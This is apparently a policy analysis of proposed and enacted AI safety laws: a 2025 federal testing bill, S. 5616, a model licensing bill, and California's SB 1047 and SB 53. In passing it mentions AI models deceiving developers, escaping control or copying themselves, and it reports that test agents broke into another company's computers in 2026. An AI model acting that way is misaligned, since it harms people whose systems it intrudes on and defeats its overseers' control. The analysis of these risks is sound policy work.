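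Even that looked difficult, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Solender reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled there would be no action on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) judged that the chance to act before the election had essentially gone.

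Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Blumenthal again urged his colleagues to support the testing bill at a Senate hearing on September 30. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, testified and recommended required evaluations during development and internal use, the stages at which S. 2938 is weakest. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, concentrated on making companies pay for the damage their agents do. Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reported the next day that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced a separate liability bill. If both chambers do not pass S. 2938 before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

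## Two 2024 drafts of a federal permission system

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework did not specify how an agency would decide on a license application. Two drafts from 2024 supply much of that procedure, but with opposite defaults. S. 5616, a Senate bill, would have let a developer release its model unless a new office in the Commerce Department blocked the release. Only the draft bill from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, would have created a license in the strict sense, by making it illegal to train or release the most dangerous models without a permit.

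### One model's path through S. 5616

Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) on December 19, 2024, with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent. The bill covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, the same threshold that S. 2938 later used. A covered model must also be general-purpose or built for fields such as biology or cyber operations, and it must be "accessible to users in the United States". That last condition looks like a drafting mistake, because the bill's main purpose is to examine models before release, yet read literally, the condition exempts a model that nobody outside the company can use yet. A court would probably not apply it that way.

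The company would not need permission to train, and no clause requires it to describe the planned model first. Once it takes steps to start a training run, it would have to follow federal standards for testing the model during development and protecting the weights from theft, and report on how it did so. Owners of data centers that could finish a 10^26-operation run in about 12 days at full speed would have to report where those facilities are.

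Before release, the company would test the model itself, using an evaluation designed by the new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, and send in the results with a written notice. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office, called this a "take-home test". It would measure how much the model adds to a person's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat, compared with what the person could do without any covered model. This baseline is well chosen, because a company could not defend a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous one. But the office could not require tests for other risks, such as a model's tendency to deceive its developers or escape their control, unless they showed up as one of the listed threats.

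The head of the office, a Senate-confirmed under secretary, could then review the results against a standard rubric within 90 days. If the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, the under secretary could ban its deployment. The under secretary would not have to conduct the review or ban a model that did badly.

The sponsors promised "a presumption of approval" and compared the process to CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. The text is even more favorable to developers, because no clause requires them to wait for the review to finish. The Commerce Secretary could probably add a waiting period by regulation, which would make the process resemble the FDA's rule for clinical trials.

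Anyone who knowingly released a banned model could go to prison for up to ten years. Other violations would bring a fine of at most $1 million a day, whereas S. 2938 makes that sum the minimum. A company whose model was banned would get an explanation and could ask for a second review and appeal to the Commerce Secretary. The bill gives no similar right to people who fear a model that the office allowed. Congress would receive yearly statistics on the reviews and their outcomes. No clause lets the office reopen a decision after a model's release, and the bill does not affect lawsuits.

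### The permits in the model bill

The Center for AI Policy announced the draft Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2024. In the announcement, *Release*, executive director Jason Green-Lowe argued that private AI companies lack the incentives to address the risk fully. The blogger thezvi reviewed the draft clause by clause in *RTFB* and mostly approved of it.

The draft sorts AI systems into tiers of concern. Models that took fewer than 10^24 operations to train would initially count as low-concern and face no restrictions. Above that threshold, the developer of a medium-concern model would have to register its training plan, test the model every month, and stop training if the model scored 80% on any of several listed benchmarks. A model would be high-concern if it had a capability that could pose major security risks, or if it was at or very near the frontier. Its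 developer would need separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights, and deployment, plus a new permit after any substantial change. A form of less than two pages would cover specialized systems, such as those for weather forecasting.

A new agency would have a year to define another tier, for extremely high-concern systems. It would then write the conditions for releasing them, considering factors such as whether the developer has a mathematical proof that the system is safe. As thezvi observed, no current system is likely to meet such conditions, so this tier would work as a ban.

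A panel of three officials, chosen at random and helped by private technical experts, would score each application against the agency's rubrics and decide it within 60 days. An applicant for a training permit would have to predict what the model will be able to do, explain why that is safe, and plan for a full halt if the prediction is wrong. The rubric for deployment covers evidence that the system is "robustly aligned" (reliably behaves as intended), a plan for shutting it down, and the danger that the system could help make weapons or copy itself. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, and the draft extends that burden to lawsuits over the rules. A court could not weaken a rule that made the criteria stricter without clear and convincing evidence that weakening it would pose no major security risk, unless the agency had exceeded its authority.

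The draft leaves the passing score and the weight of each factor to the agency, and thezvi worried that a company could collect points for good paperwork. If the agency simply added up the points, excellent insurance and cybersecurity could make up for a poor result on a weapons test. The agency could prevent this by making some items mandatory, but the draft doesn't require it to.

The President could also declare an AI emergency for up to a year without a vote in Congress, and could then suspend permits, seize weights or halt all frontier development. Except for bona fide errors, developers would be strictly liable for harm, meaning that an injured person would not need to prove carelessness. A permit would therefore give a developer little protection in court unless judges treated reliance on it as a bona fide error.

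The public would have a modest role. People could comment on the agency's proposed rules, including the rubrics, but on individual applications they would depend on officials, among them a Deputy Administrator for Public Interest. Jules Robins, a reader whom thezvi quoted, liked giving someone other than the agency's head legal standing to object that the agency was not cautious enough, but regretted that confidentiality rules could silence the deputy. A company that lost could go to an appeal board and then to court. This seemed backwards to thezvi, because a mistaken approval is the worse error and only the applicant gets several attempts.

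### An invented application

A hypothetical company trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations, enough to put it at the frontier in 2024. In a biological-weapons test, 5 in 100 novices working without a frontier model can write a workable plan for producing a dangerous virus, compared with 30 in 100 who use the new model. The company adds a filter that blocks most of the relevant questions, and the figure for novices using the model falls to 8 in 100.

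| Stage | S. 5616 | Center for AI Policy's model bill |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The company needs no permission | Illegal without a training permit |
| Release without the filter (30 in 100) | Probably no, if the office reviews the model | Almost certainly no |
| Release with the filter (8 in 100) | Yes or no, depending on the office's rubric | Probably yes with conditions, if the total score is high enough |
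| Officials miss the deadline | The company may release the model | Release remains illegal |
| The company later turns off the filter | No clause reopens the review | A felony, if the permit required the filter |

The model bill could stop this project much earlier than S. 5616 could. If the company had predicted that at most 10 in 100 novices would succeed, a result of 30 during training would trigger its plan for failed predictions, and the company would have to tell the government. Under S. 5616, the company would not have to report the same result to the office until it was ready to release its model.

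With the filter on, the case is close, and neither draft settles it. S. 5616 requires the office to measure the increase in risk, here 3 in 100, but doesn't set a limit. The under secretary would set one when writing the rubric, which would go to Congress within a year of enactment. The model bill's panel could add conditions that S. 5616 does not provide for, such as an outside audit or compulsory insurance, but officials would also set its passing score. An explicit approval under either draft would still do more than ratify the developer's judgment, because someone else would have judged the remaining risk. If the office let the 90 days run out, only the company would have judged it.

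The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose the testers could only place the true figure with the filter between 4 and 20 in 100. The model would probably go on sale under S. 5616, because the under secretary would have trouble showing that the safeguards were insufficient. It would probably stay off the market under the model bill, because the company would have equal trouble showing the panel that the safeguards were sufficient.

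Publishing the weights would change the answer again, because users could remove the filter. According to thezvi, an open model would fail five of the deployment criteria, although the draft requires panels to weigh the benefits of open source and forbids automatic refusals.

### Expertise, delay and political control

S. 5616 would let the office hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules. It would also authorize $50 million for the office, though Congress would still have to provide the money. By comparison, *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the center-left think tank Third Way, put the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at $15 million and judged it too small to assess models systematically. That center now tests models for the Commerce Department on a voluntary basis. The model bill would create a new agency. A political professional whom thezvi consulted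 considered this the bill's biggest mistake and would have used an existing department.

Delays would burden developers. Under S. 5616, a company that lost its first review, its second review and its appeal could wait about nine months, in an industry that releases major models every few months. The first 90 days would begin only when the office accepted the company's notice, so a slow office could lengthen the wait. Still, most of that wait would affect only companies whose models officials had already found dangerous. The model bill sets a shorter deadline but applies it to each permit, and it allows for the possibility that the panels may lack the capacity to meet the deadline.

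The model bill tries to keep the agency from falling behind, but it goes too far by letting the agency impose a decision that elected representatives have just refused. When Congress strikes down a federal agency's rule, the agency may not reissue one that is substantially the same. Under the draft, a rule would count as different if a single important threshold or consequence changed by 20%. If Congress rejected a threshold of 10^25 operations, the agency could adopt one of 1.2 × 10^25. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who called the draft the most authoritarian technology legislation he had read, singled out this part of the text, and thezvi agreed that the 20% clause should go.

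Critics also fear that officials would use permits to reward friends. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in 2026 that a regulatory choke point would inevitably become a tool of political power, and argued that voluntary testing needs no new law. The model bill is especially vulnerable to this criticism because it lets panels consider an applicant's reputation, which thezvi admitted could be a prelude to denying Elon Musk a permit. But a voluntary scheme cannot stop a company that declines to take part, and the lack of a statute has not kept politics out. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, described the Trump administration's interventions since April 2026 as a de facto licensing regime. A law with stated grounds, deadlines and appeals might restrain an administration more than the current arrangement.

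### Does the Constitution allow a license for a model?

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the model bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". American courts almost always reject prior restraints, which are government bans on speech before it occurs. thezvi replied that libertarian critics say such things about every bill, a complaint that may be fair but does not address the legal objection.

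Mark and Scher (2025) answer the objection more fully in *Governing AI R&D*, and they take it seriously even though Scher works at MIRI. They first consider whether a model is speech. In the 1990s a federal court agreed with Daniel Bernstein that requiring an export license for his encryption software restrained his speech, because he used the code to communicate ideas to other researchers. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which only instruct a machine. They think it probably also protects text that people use a model to write. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these questions.

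If a court did find protected speech, a licensing scheme could still survive if it had clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a requirement that the government justify each refusal. S. 5616 does fairly well on this test because it sets a deadline and requires the under secretary to find a risk before banning a model. It does not mention appeals to a court, but general administrative law would probably provide them. The model bill provides for court appeals and sets a deadline, but its open-ended scoring is a weak standard, and it puts the burden of proof on the applicant. Requiring developers to show that their models are safe gives the draft most of its strength against uncertain dangers, but it is also the draft's greatest constitutional weakness.

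The government could avoid the four safeguards by persuading a court that its tests are content-neutral and concern what software does. It would then need to show only that the rule is substantially related to an important interest. Courts have upheld limits on code for untraceable "ghost guns". A biological-weapons test makes this argument harder because it judges a model by the text it produces, so a court might demand a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. Mark and Scher think the government could meet even that standard. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government bar a group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organizations, without proof that an attack was imminent. They expect judges to find the danger of biological weapons more convincing than the danger of losing control of AI. S.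 5616 is easier to defend partly because it leaves out loss of control, the danger that most worried Bengio and Russell.

Mark and Scher see a larger obstacle in administrative law. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance, so it could not base a licensing system on an older statute. Both drafts address this by expressly granting that authority. Mark and Scher also doubt that ordinary rulemaking can keep pace with AI, the problem the model bill's shortcuts were meant to solve.

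### What became of the drafts

S. 5616 went to the Senate Commerce Committee about two weeks before that Congress ended and Romney left office. In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), Green-Lowe praised even the presumption of approval as business-friendly, but conceded that the bill had come too late to pass. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the bill as defunct in its entry *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*.

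The Center for AI Policy rewrote its draft in April 2025 as the Responsible AI Act. According to its *Model Legislation* (2025), permits would now rest on independent private audits, which would reduce the expertise the government needs but give auditors more influence over how much risk is acceptable. The Center later ran out of funding and stopped most of its work.

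## California's SB 1047 and the duty to avoid unreasonable risk

California's legislature got further than Congress, passing SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risk, in August 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, who wrote the bill, spent much of that year denying that it was a licensing scheme. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) wrote that he had considered requiring a state license before the release of a frontier model and had rejected the idea. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), also denied that the bill created a "state-sponsored licensing regime". Under the final text, a company could have trained and released a model without anyone's permission. The release would have been illegal if it carried an "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties or a comparable disaster, but no official would have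 told the company beforehand whether it did. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

### What the final text required

The version that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covers a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covers a model made by further training, or "fine-tuning", a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the computing thresholds every year, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. According to an 80,000 Hours interview with a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, no model that existed that August met the threshold.

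The bill aims to prevent "critical harms". These include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The same thresholds as for cyberattacks apply when a model acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition also covers other grave harms of comparable severity, but excludes harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The bill does not specify how many deaths or injuries amount to mass casualties.

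Before training, a developer would have to secure the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would describe the tests, the safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer would publish a redacted copy, and the attorney general could ask for the full one. The shutdown duty would apply only to copies that the developer controls, so a developer could still publish a model's weights.

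Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the developer could not release it, or use it internally except for training, evaluation or legal compliance. SB 1047 was stricter here than Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, which did not cover internal use.

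From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and the developer would have published a redacted report. A senior officer would also have signed a yearly statement to the attorney general. The statement had to assess the harms the model might cause and the risk that the company's own protocol would fail to prevent them, but it did not have to give numbers. The first statement was due within 30 days after release, and no clause required a company to send its test results sooner. In the hypothetical case where 8 in 100 novices could plan a virus with the filtered model and 5 in 100 could without it, the company could have released the model and told the attorney general a month later.

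Only the attorney general could sue developers for breaking these duties. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the first penalty would be at most $10 million. That is far less than the damage from a $500 million disaster, but the attorney general could also seek damages, and could ask a court for an injunction before anyone was hurt.

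### How the bill lost its regulator

Early drafts gave the state a larger role. The March version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), created a Frontier Model Division to issue safety standards, accredit auditors and review developers' filings. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, and certify its answer under penalty of perjury. A developer that could rule them out was exempt from most of the other duties.

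Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* quotes a startup critic who thought perjury penalties made sense for statements about the past but not for predictions about a general-purpose technology. The California Chamber of Commerce called the rule a catch-22 because developers had to train a model to learn whether they were allowed to skip the safeguards. In June the Assembly committee accepted part of this objection and removed the exemption. This made the bill stricter because every developer of a covered model would now have all the duties.

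The same committee made two other changes that moved the bill closer to licensing. The earlier text told developers to "refrain" from a release that carried unreasonable risk, which arguably asked only for their best efforts, and the committee replaced this with a ban. It also required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a model. The committee denied that it was creating a licensing regime, but this was true only in the narrow sense that the certificate would come from a private auditor rather than a public body. Release without the certificate would have been illegal, and the Division would have decided who could issue one.

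The final text has no such certificate, and its other large changes followed a request from a developer. In July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill if legislators removed the Division, the references to perjury and most enforcement before harm occurs. It wanted companies to publish protocols whose contents the state would neither prescribe nor enforce. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability. Anthropic argued that AI safety was too new for fixed rules. Its own safety policy was less than a year old and had proved ambiguous in many places when the company first applied it to a product launch. It also argued that an agency with no experience of building frontier models might require the wrong precautions.

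That is a fair argument against detailed rules but a weaker one against letting officials act early, because under Anthropic's plan the developer alone would have decided whether its precautions were adequate until people died or the danger was imminent.

Wiener accepted much of the request. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Calvin, a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes. The amendments dropped the Division and the penalty of perjury, and limited civil penalties against developers to violations that cause harm or an imminent threat. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of "reasonable care", which Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) calls a lower standard. They gave responsibility for the computing threshold, the safety guidance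 and the rules for auditors to the existing Government Operations Agency, whose decisions needed approval from a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

The legislature did not make all the changes Anthropic wanted. It kept the clause on other grave harms, the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, and the provision for injunctions before harm occurs. In a letter to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and its own proposal. It judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain.

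The amendments reduced officials' power but increased public disclosure. Developers had to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions, instead of sending them to the Division. Only the attorney general, whose office enforces many kinds of law, including those on fraud and water pollution, could act on a bad protocol. The Division would never have approved individual models, so the state mainly lost expertise. A lawyer deciding whether a company's virology tests were good enough would have had to rely on the auditor's report and some nonbinding guidance.

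In 2025 Anthropic said that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the SB 1047 effort. That phrase describes the spring drafts better than the bill that passed. Anthropic's August 2024 letter had noted that companies would have to adopt some protocol but could decide its details.

### What makes a risk unreasonable?

In an interview, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) asked Wiener what an unreasonable risk was and who would decide. He answered that if developers' tests revealed a catastrophic risk, they would have to try to reduce it but would not have to eliminate it. Neither he nor the bill set a limit on the remaining risk. A ban on unreasonable risk implies that some risk of mass casualties is reasonable, and that a company may impose it without breaking this law.

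The phrase comes from the law of negligence, under which people must pay for injuries they cause through carelessness. American lawyers often explain it with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A person is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

A careful company would install a $5 million safeguard that lowered the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in a thousand, because it would prevent an expected loss of $10 million. If the safeguard lowered the chance by only one in ten thousand, the expected saving would be $1 million, and the company could reasonably leave it out. Courts seldom have such figures and do not usually calculate like this, but the example shows that even a large risk can count as reasonable if it is too expensive to reduce. Keeping a model off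 the market is also a precaution, and its burden is everything the model would have earned or achieved. By this reasoning, a developer could lawfully release a quite dangerous model if it were useful enough.

SB 1047 lists four considerations for judging a developer's care: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compares with those of developers of similar models, and how rigorously it investigated the risk. The comparison with other developers is the most worrying. If every frontier company tolerated the same danger, each would look careful by comparison, and the industry would in effect have set its own limit on acceptable risk. Under the bill, the considerations are "relevant but not conclusive", so a court could still find the whole industry careless. Judge Learned Hand ruled similarly in 1932, when he held a tugboat company responsible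 for not carrying radios even though most of its competitors didn't carry them either.

The legislature arguably authorized the risk that remained. Legislators considered the possibility of mass death, banned the unreasonable risk, and knowingly left the rest lawful. Wiener wrote that developers "don't have to reduce risk to zero", which he thought impossible. After an epidemic, a company could have told a jury that elected representatives had weighed this danger and accepted it.

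The opposing view is that the bill only applied ordinary negligence law to a new technology. California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and Wiener stressed to Piper that this liability was much broader than anything in his bill, since any injured person can sue under it. SB 1047 would not have changed that. Its duties were "cumulative" with existing ones and relieved nobody of any other duty, so complying with it would not have given a company a defense. Developers could already release a model that carried a reasonable risk before the bill.

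This second view describes the legal effect more accurately. SB 1047 stated no level of danger and approved no model, so it did not authorize a risk in the strict sense. But it went further than ordinary negligence law. It would have let the attorney general go to court before anyone was injured, and its ban on release, as written, depended on how dangerous the model was rather than on how careful the company had been. A developer that took every sensible precaution but still built an unreasonably dangerous model could not have released it. A court might have blurred this distinction, because the bill's four considerations concern only care.

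The legislature left judges and juries to decide which risks were unreasonable, and they would probably have done so after a disaster. Calvin described the bar for an injunction as "high but reachable", since California law requires a threat of irreparable injury. The attorney general would have had to prove the danger, perhaps without having seen the test results. Until a court ruled, the developer's own view of what was reasonable would have prevailed in practice, although no official would have endorsed it.

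According to Longterm Wiki's summary, law professor Gabriel Weil argued in an article on an earlier draft of the bill that developers should bear the risk of harm that remains after they have taken the required precautions, because nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe. A court would then not need to decide whether a risk was reasonable, since the company would pay either way. Wiener had considered automatic liability and rejected it as too harsh.

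### Support, opposition and the votes

The California Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024. According to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia entry, the Assembly passed the amended version 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to it 30 to 9 the next day. Senate opposition had grown from one member to nine, although the bill had become milder.

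The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill. Its endorsers included Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had directed the Pentagon's AI center, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense. Supporters mainly argued that the bill would hold companies to promises they had already made. Most leading developers had published safety policies, but, as Anthropic pointed out to Newsom, nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its policy or its test results.

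OpenAI opposed the bill and said that the federal government should regulate AI. Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticize any provision of the bill. Fifteen months before the letter, Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing system under which OpenAI could lose its license, and SB 1047 required far less. Federal law makes sense in principle because an epidemic would cross state borders, but Congress had passed no such law.

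The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead. The startup investor Y Combinator, the California Chamber of Commerce, several technology trade associations and Democrats on the US House science committee also opposed it. In a letter of August 19, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the amendments but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". The complaint that the bill would hurt startups was weak, because few of them spend $100 million on training one model.

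The complaint about open models was stronger. A company that published a model's weights would have remained responsible for versions that other people fine-tuned for less than $10 million. The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of such versions. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, whereas a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000. Someone could therefore remove the safeguards for a tiny fraction of the original cost, and the developer would have had to take that into account before release. This seems right for a model that could help kill thousands of people, but uncertainty about how a court would rule might have discouraged a useful release of a less dangerous one.

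Supporters also appealed to public opinion. Piper mentioned a poll in which 77% of Californians favored the bill, more than half of them strongly. Few respondents can have read the bill, so the result depends heavily on how the pollster described it. Most people will agree that companies should test powerful models for safety, but they might answer differently if the question mentioned new regulators, fines and companies leaving the state, even though neither description would be false. The poll is decent evidence that Californians wanted some safety law, but it gives little evidence of whether they wanted this one or how much risk they would accept under it.

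### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he thought a law for California alone might well be warranted. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

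Governor Newsom was right that the bill could miss dangerous smaller models. The agency could have lowered the computing threshold from 2027, but a dangerous model that cost $90 million to train would have escaped the law until the legislature acted. But that was a reason to add smaller models to the bill, and the veto left models of every size outside it. His objection that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting has the same weakness as IBM's 2023 proposal to the US Senate, because a terrorist will not register a use as high-risk. He also wanted regulation to be based on evidence, and the bill would have produced some by requiring developers to record their tests and publish audits.

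Wiener responded that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to a statement quoted by *California ai safety bill 1047 vetoed gavin newsom*. This was an exaggeration by his own account, since he had spent months explaining that injured people could already sue. Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) accused Newsom of giving up the country's best chance at responsible rules. The Chamber of Commerce was grateful for the veto, and CalChamber (2024) said the bill would have stifled innovation and threatened California's position in the industry.

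### One official against two chambers

Newsom's veto was democratically legitimate, even though large majorities in both chambers had voted for the bill. Californians had elected him too, the state constitution gives him the veto, and he published his reasons. Legislators could have overridden him with two-thirds of each chamber (27 senators and 54 Assembly members). The last Senate vote was above that level and the Assembly vote was six short. The legislature had not overridden a veto in more than forty years, and FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists the bill's last action as consideration of the veto, still pending.

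The process before the veto was also more open than anything Congress had done. Wiener published an outline in September 2023, several committees held hearings, and he changed the text in response to critics. However, organized groups had most of the influence, and a company that the bill would regulate had asked for the amendments that did most to reduce public control. People in other states and countries, who would share the danger, could not vote for the legislators or the governor.

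The more serious problem for legitimacy is that, with no licensing statute in force, Newsom's veto let developers keep deciding for themselves how much risk to impose, subject to lawsuits after the fact. He did not approve that risk, and he said he wanted safety protocols and enforceable consequences. But the people exposed to it could get a limit only if both chambers and the governor agreed, so a refusal by any one of the three was enough to leave the decision with developers.

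Newsom then convened a group of experts to advise on frontier models. Their report shaped Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which became law in 2025 without a ban on unreasonable risk.

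## California's SB 53 and the duty to disclose

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them. It sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be and gives no official the power to stop one. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and state officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report the break-in.

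### From the veto to disclosure

The experts whom Newsom convened after the veto published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) and described their approach as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out such laws, explains that rules written too early may lock in bad policy, while waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law is supposed to ease this dilemma. Companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own precautions and publish the evidence for them, and public bodies check what the companies say.

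This suited Newsom, who had asked in his veto message for rules based on evidence. Wiener used the experts' recommendations to expand SB 53 into a disclosure law. His press release of July 9, 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, called it a first-in-the-nation requirement for the largest AI companies. Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047 had been that it focused on the largest and most expensive models. SB 53 still singled out models trained with the most computing power, but he signed it, so he may have cared more about how heavy the duties were than about which models they covered.

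Legislators weakened the bill before it reached the governor. According to successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version required a yearly outside audit from 2030 and a safety protocol that described the company's testing "in specific detail". The final version requires no audit, and a company need only describe how it "approaches" testing and other topics. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying. Legislators did broaden the bill in one respect. In July it covered risks of more than 100 deaths, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, while the final law covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

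Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough", as quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property.

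In the statute's definition, "foreseeable" excludes dangers that nobody could reasonably have expected, and "material" excludes trivial ones, but the statute attaches no probability to either word. A judge might consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic material when a developer did not. "Storage" and "use" extend the definition to models the company has not released, including one that thieves might steal. The model need only contribute materially to the harm, so the definition can apply even if a terrorist did most of the work. The limit to a single incident excludes harm that builds up slowly. A model that helped to kill 40 people in each of a hundred unrelated attacks would not reach the threshold.

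The model must also do one of three things in the incident: give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escape the control of its developer or user; or, with "no meaningful human oversight", carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The oversight condition leaves a gap. If criminals closely direct a model while it shuts down a city's hospitals, they are arguably overseeing it, and the attack would then fall outside the definition no matter how many patients die. SB 1047 covered mass casualties from any model-enabled cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

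SB 53 also lists three exclusions. The first is information that anyone can get in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore point to a textbook, but not to a rival's chatbot. This limit is sensible for the same reason as the baseline in S. 5616. The second exclusion, lawful activity of the federal government, removes most military and intelligence uses. The third covers harm that a model causes together with other software if the model did not materially contribute. It adds little, since the definition already requires a material contribution. Under a separate clause, a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage.

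SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to companies above both thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Shortly after the law passed, outside analysts thought that only a few models were large enough. A startup that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing could train an equally powerful model and have far fewer duties. It would have to publish a basic report on the model, report serious incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk. But the law's fines apply only to large developers, so the attorney general would need another statute to punish a startup that failed to meet these requirements.

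The Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. Only the legislature can adopt them.

### How the company writes its own rules

Each large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, the response to accidents, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The most important topic is the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not set these thresholds or specify what the company must do when a model crosses one. A California Assembly committee wrote in a September 2025 analysis that the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

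When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outsiders were involved. The report may come out with the model, so the public may have no time to object before the release. The developer may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security if published, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

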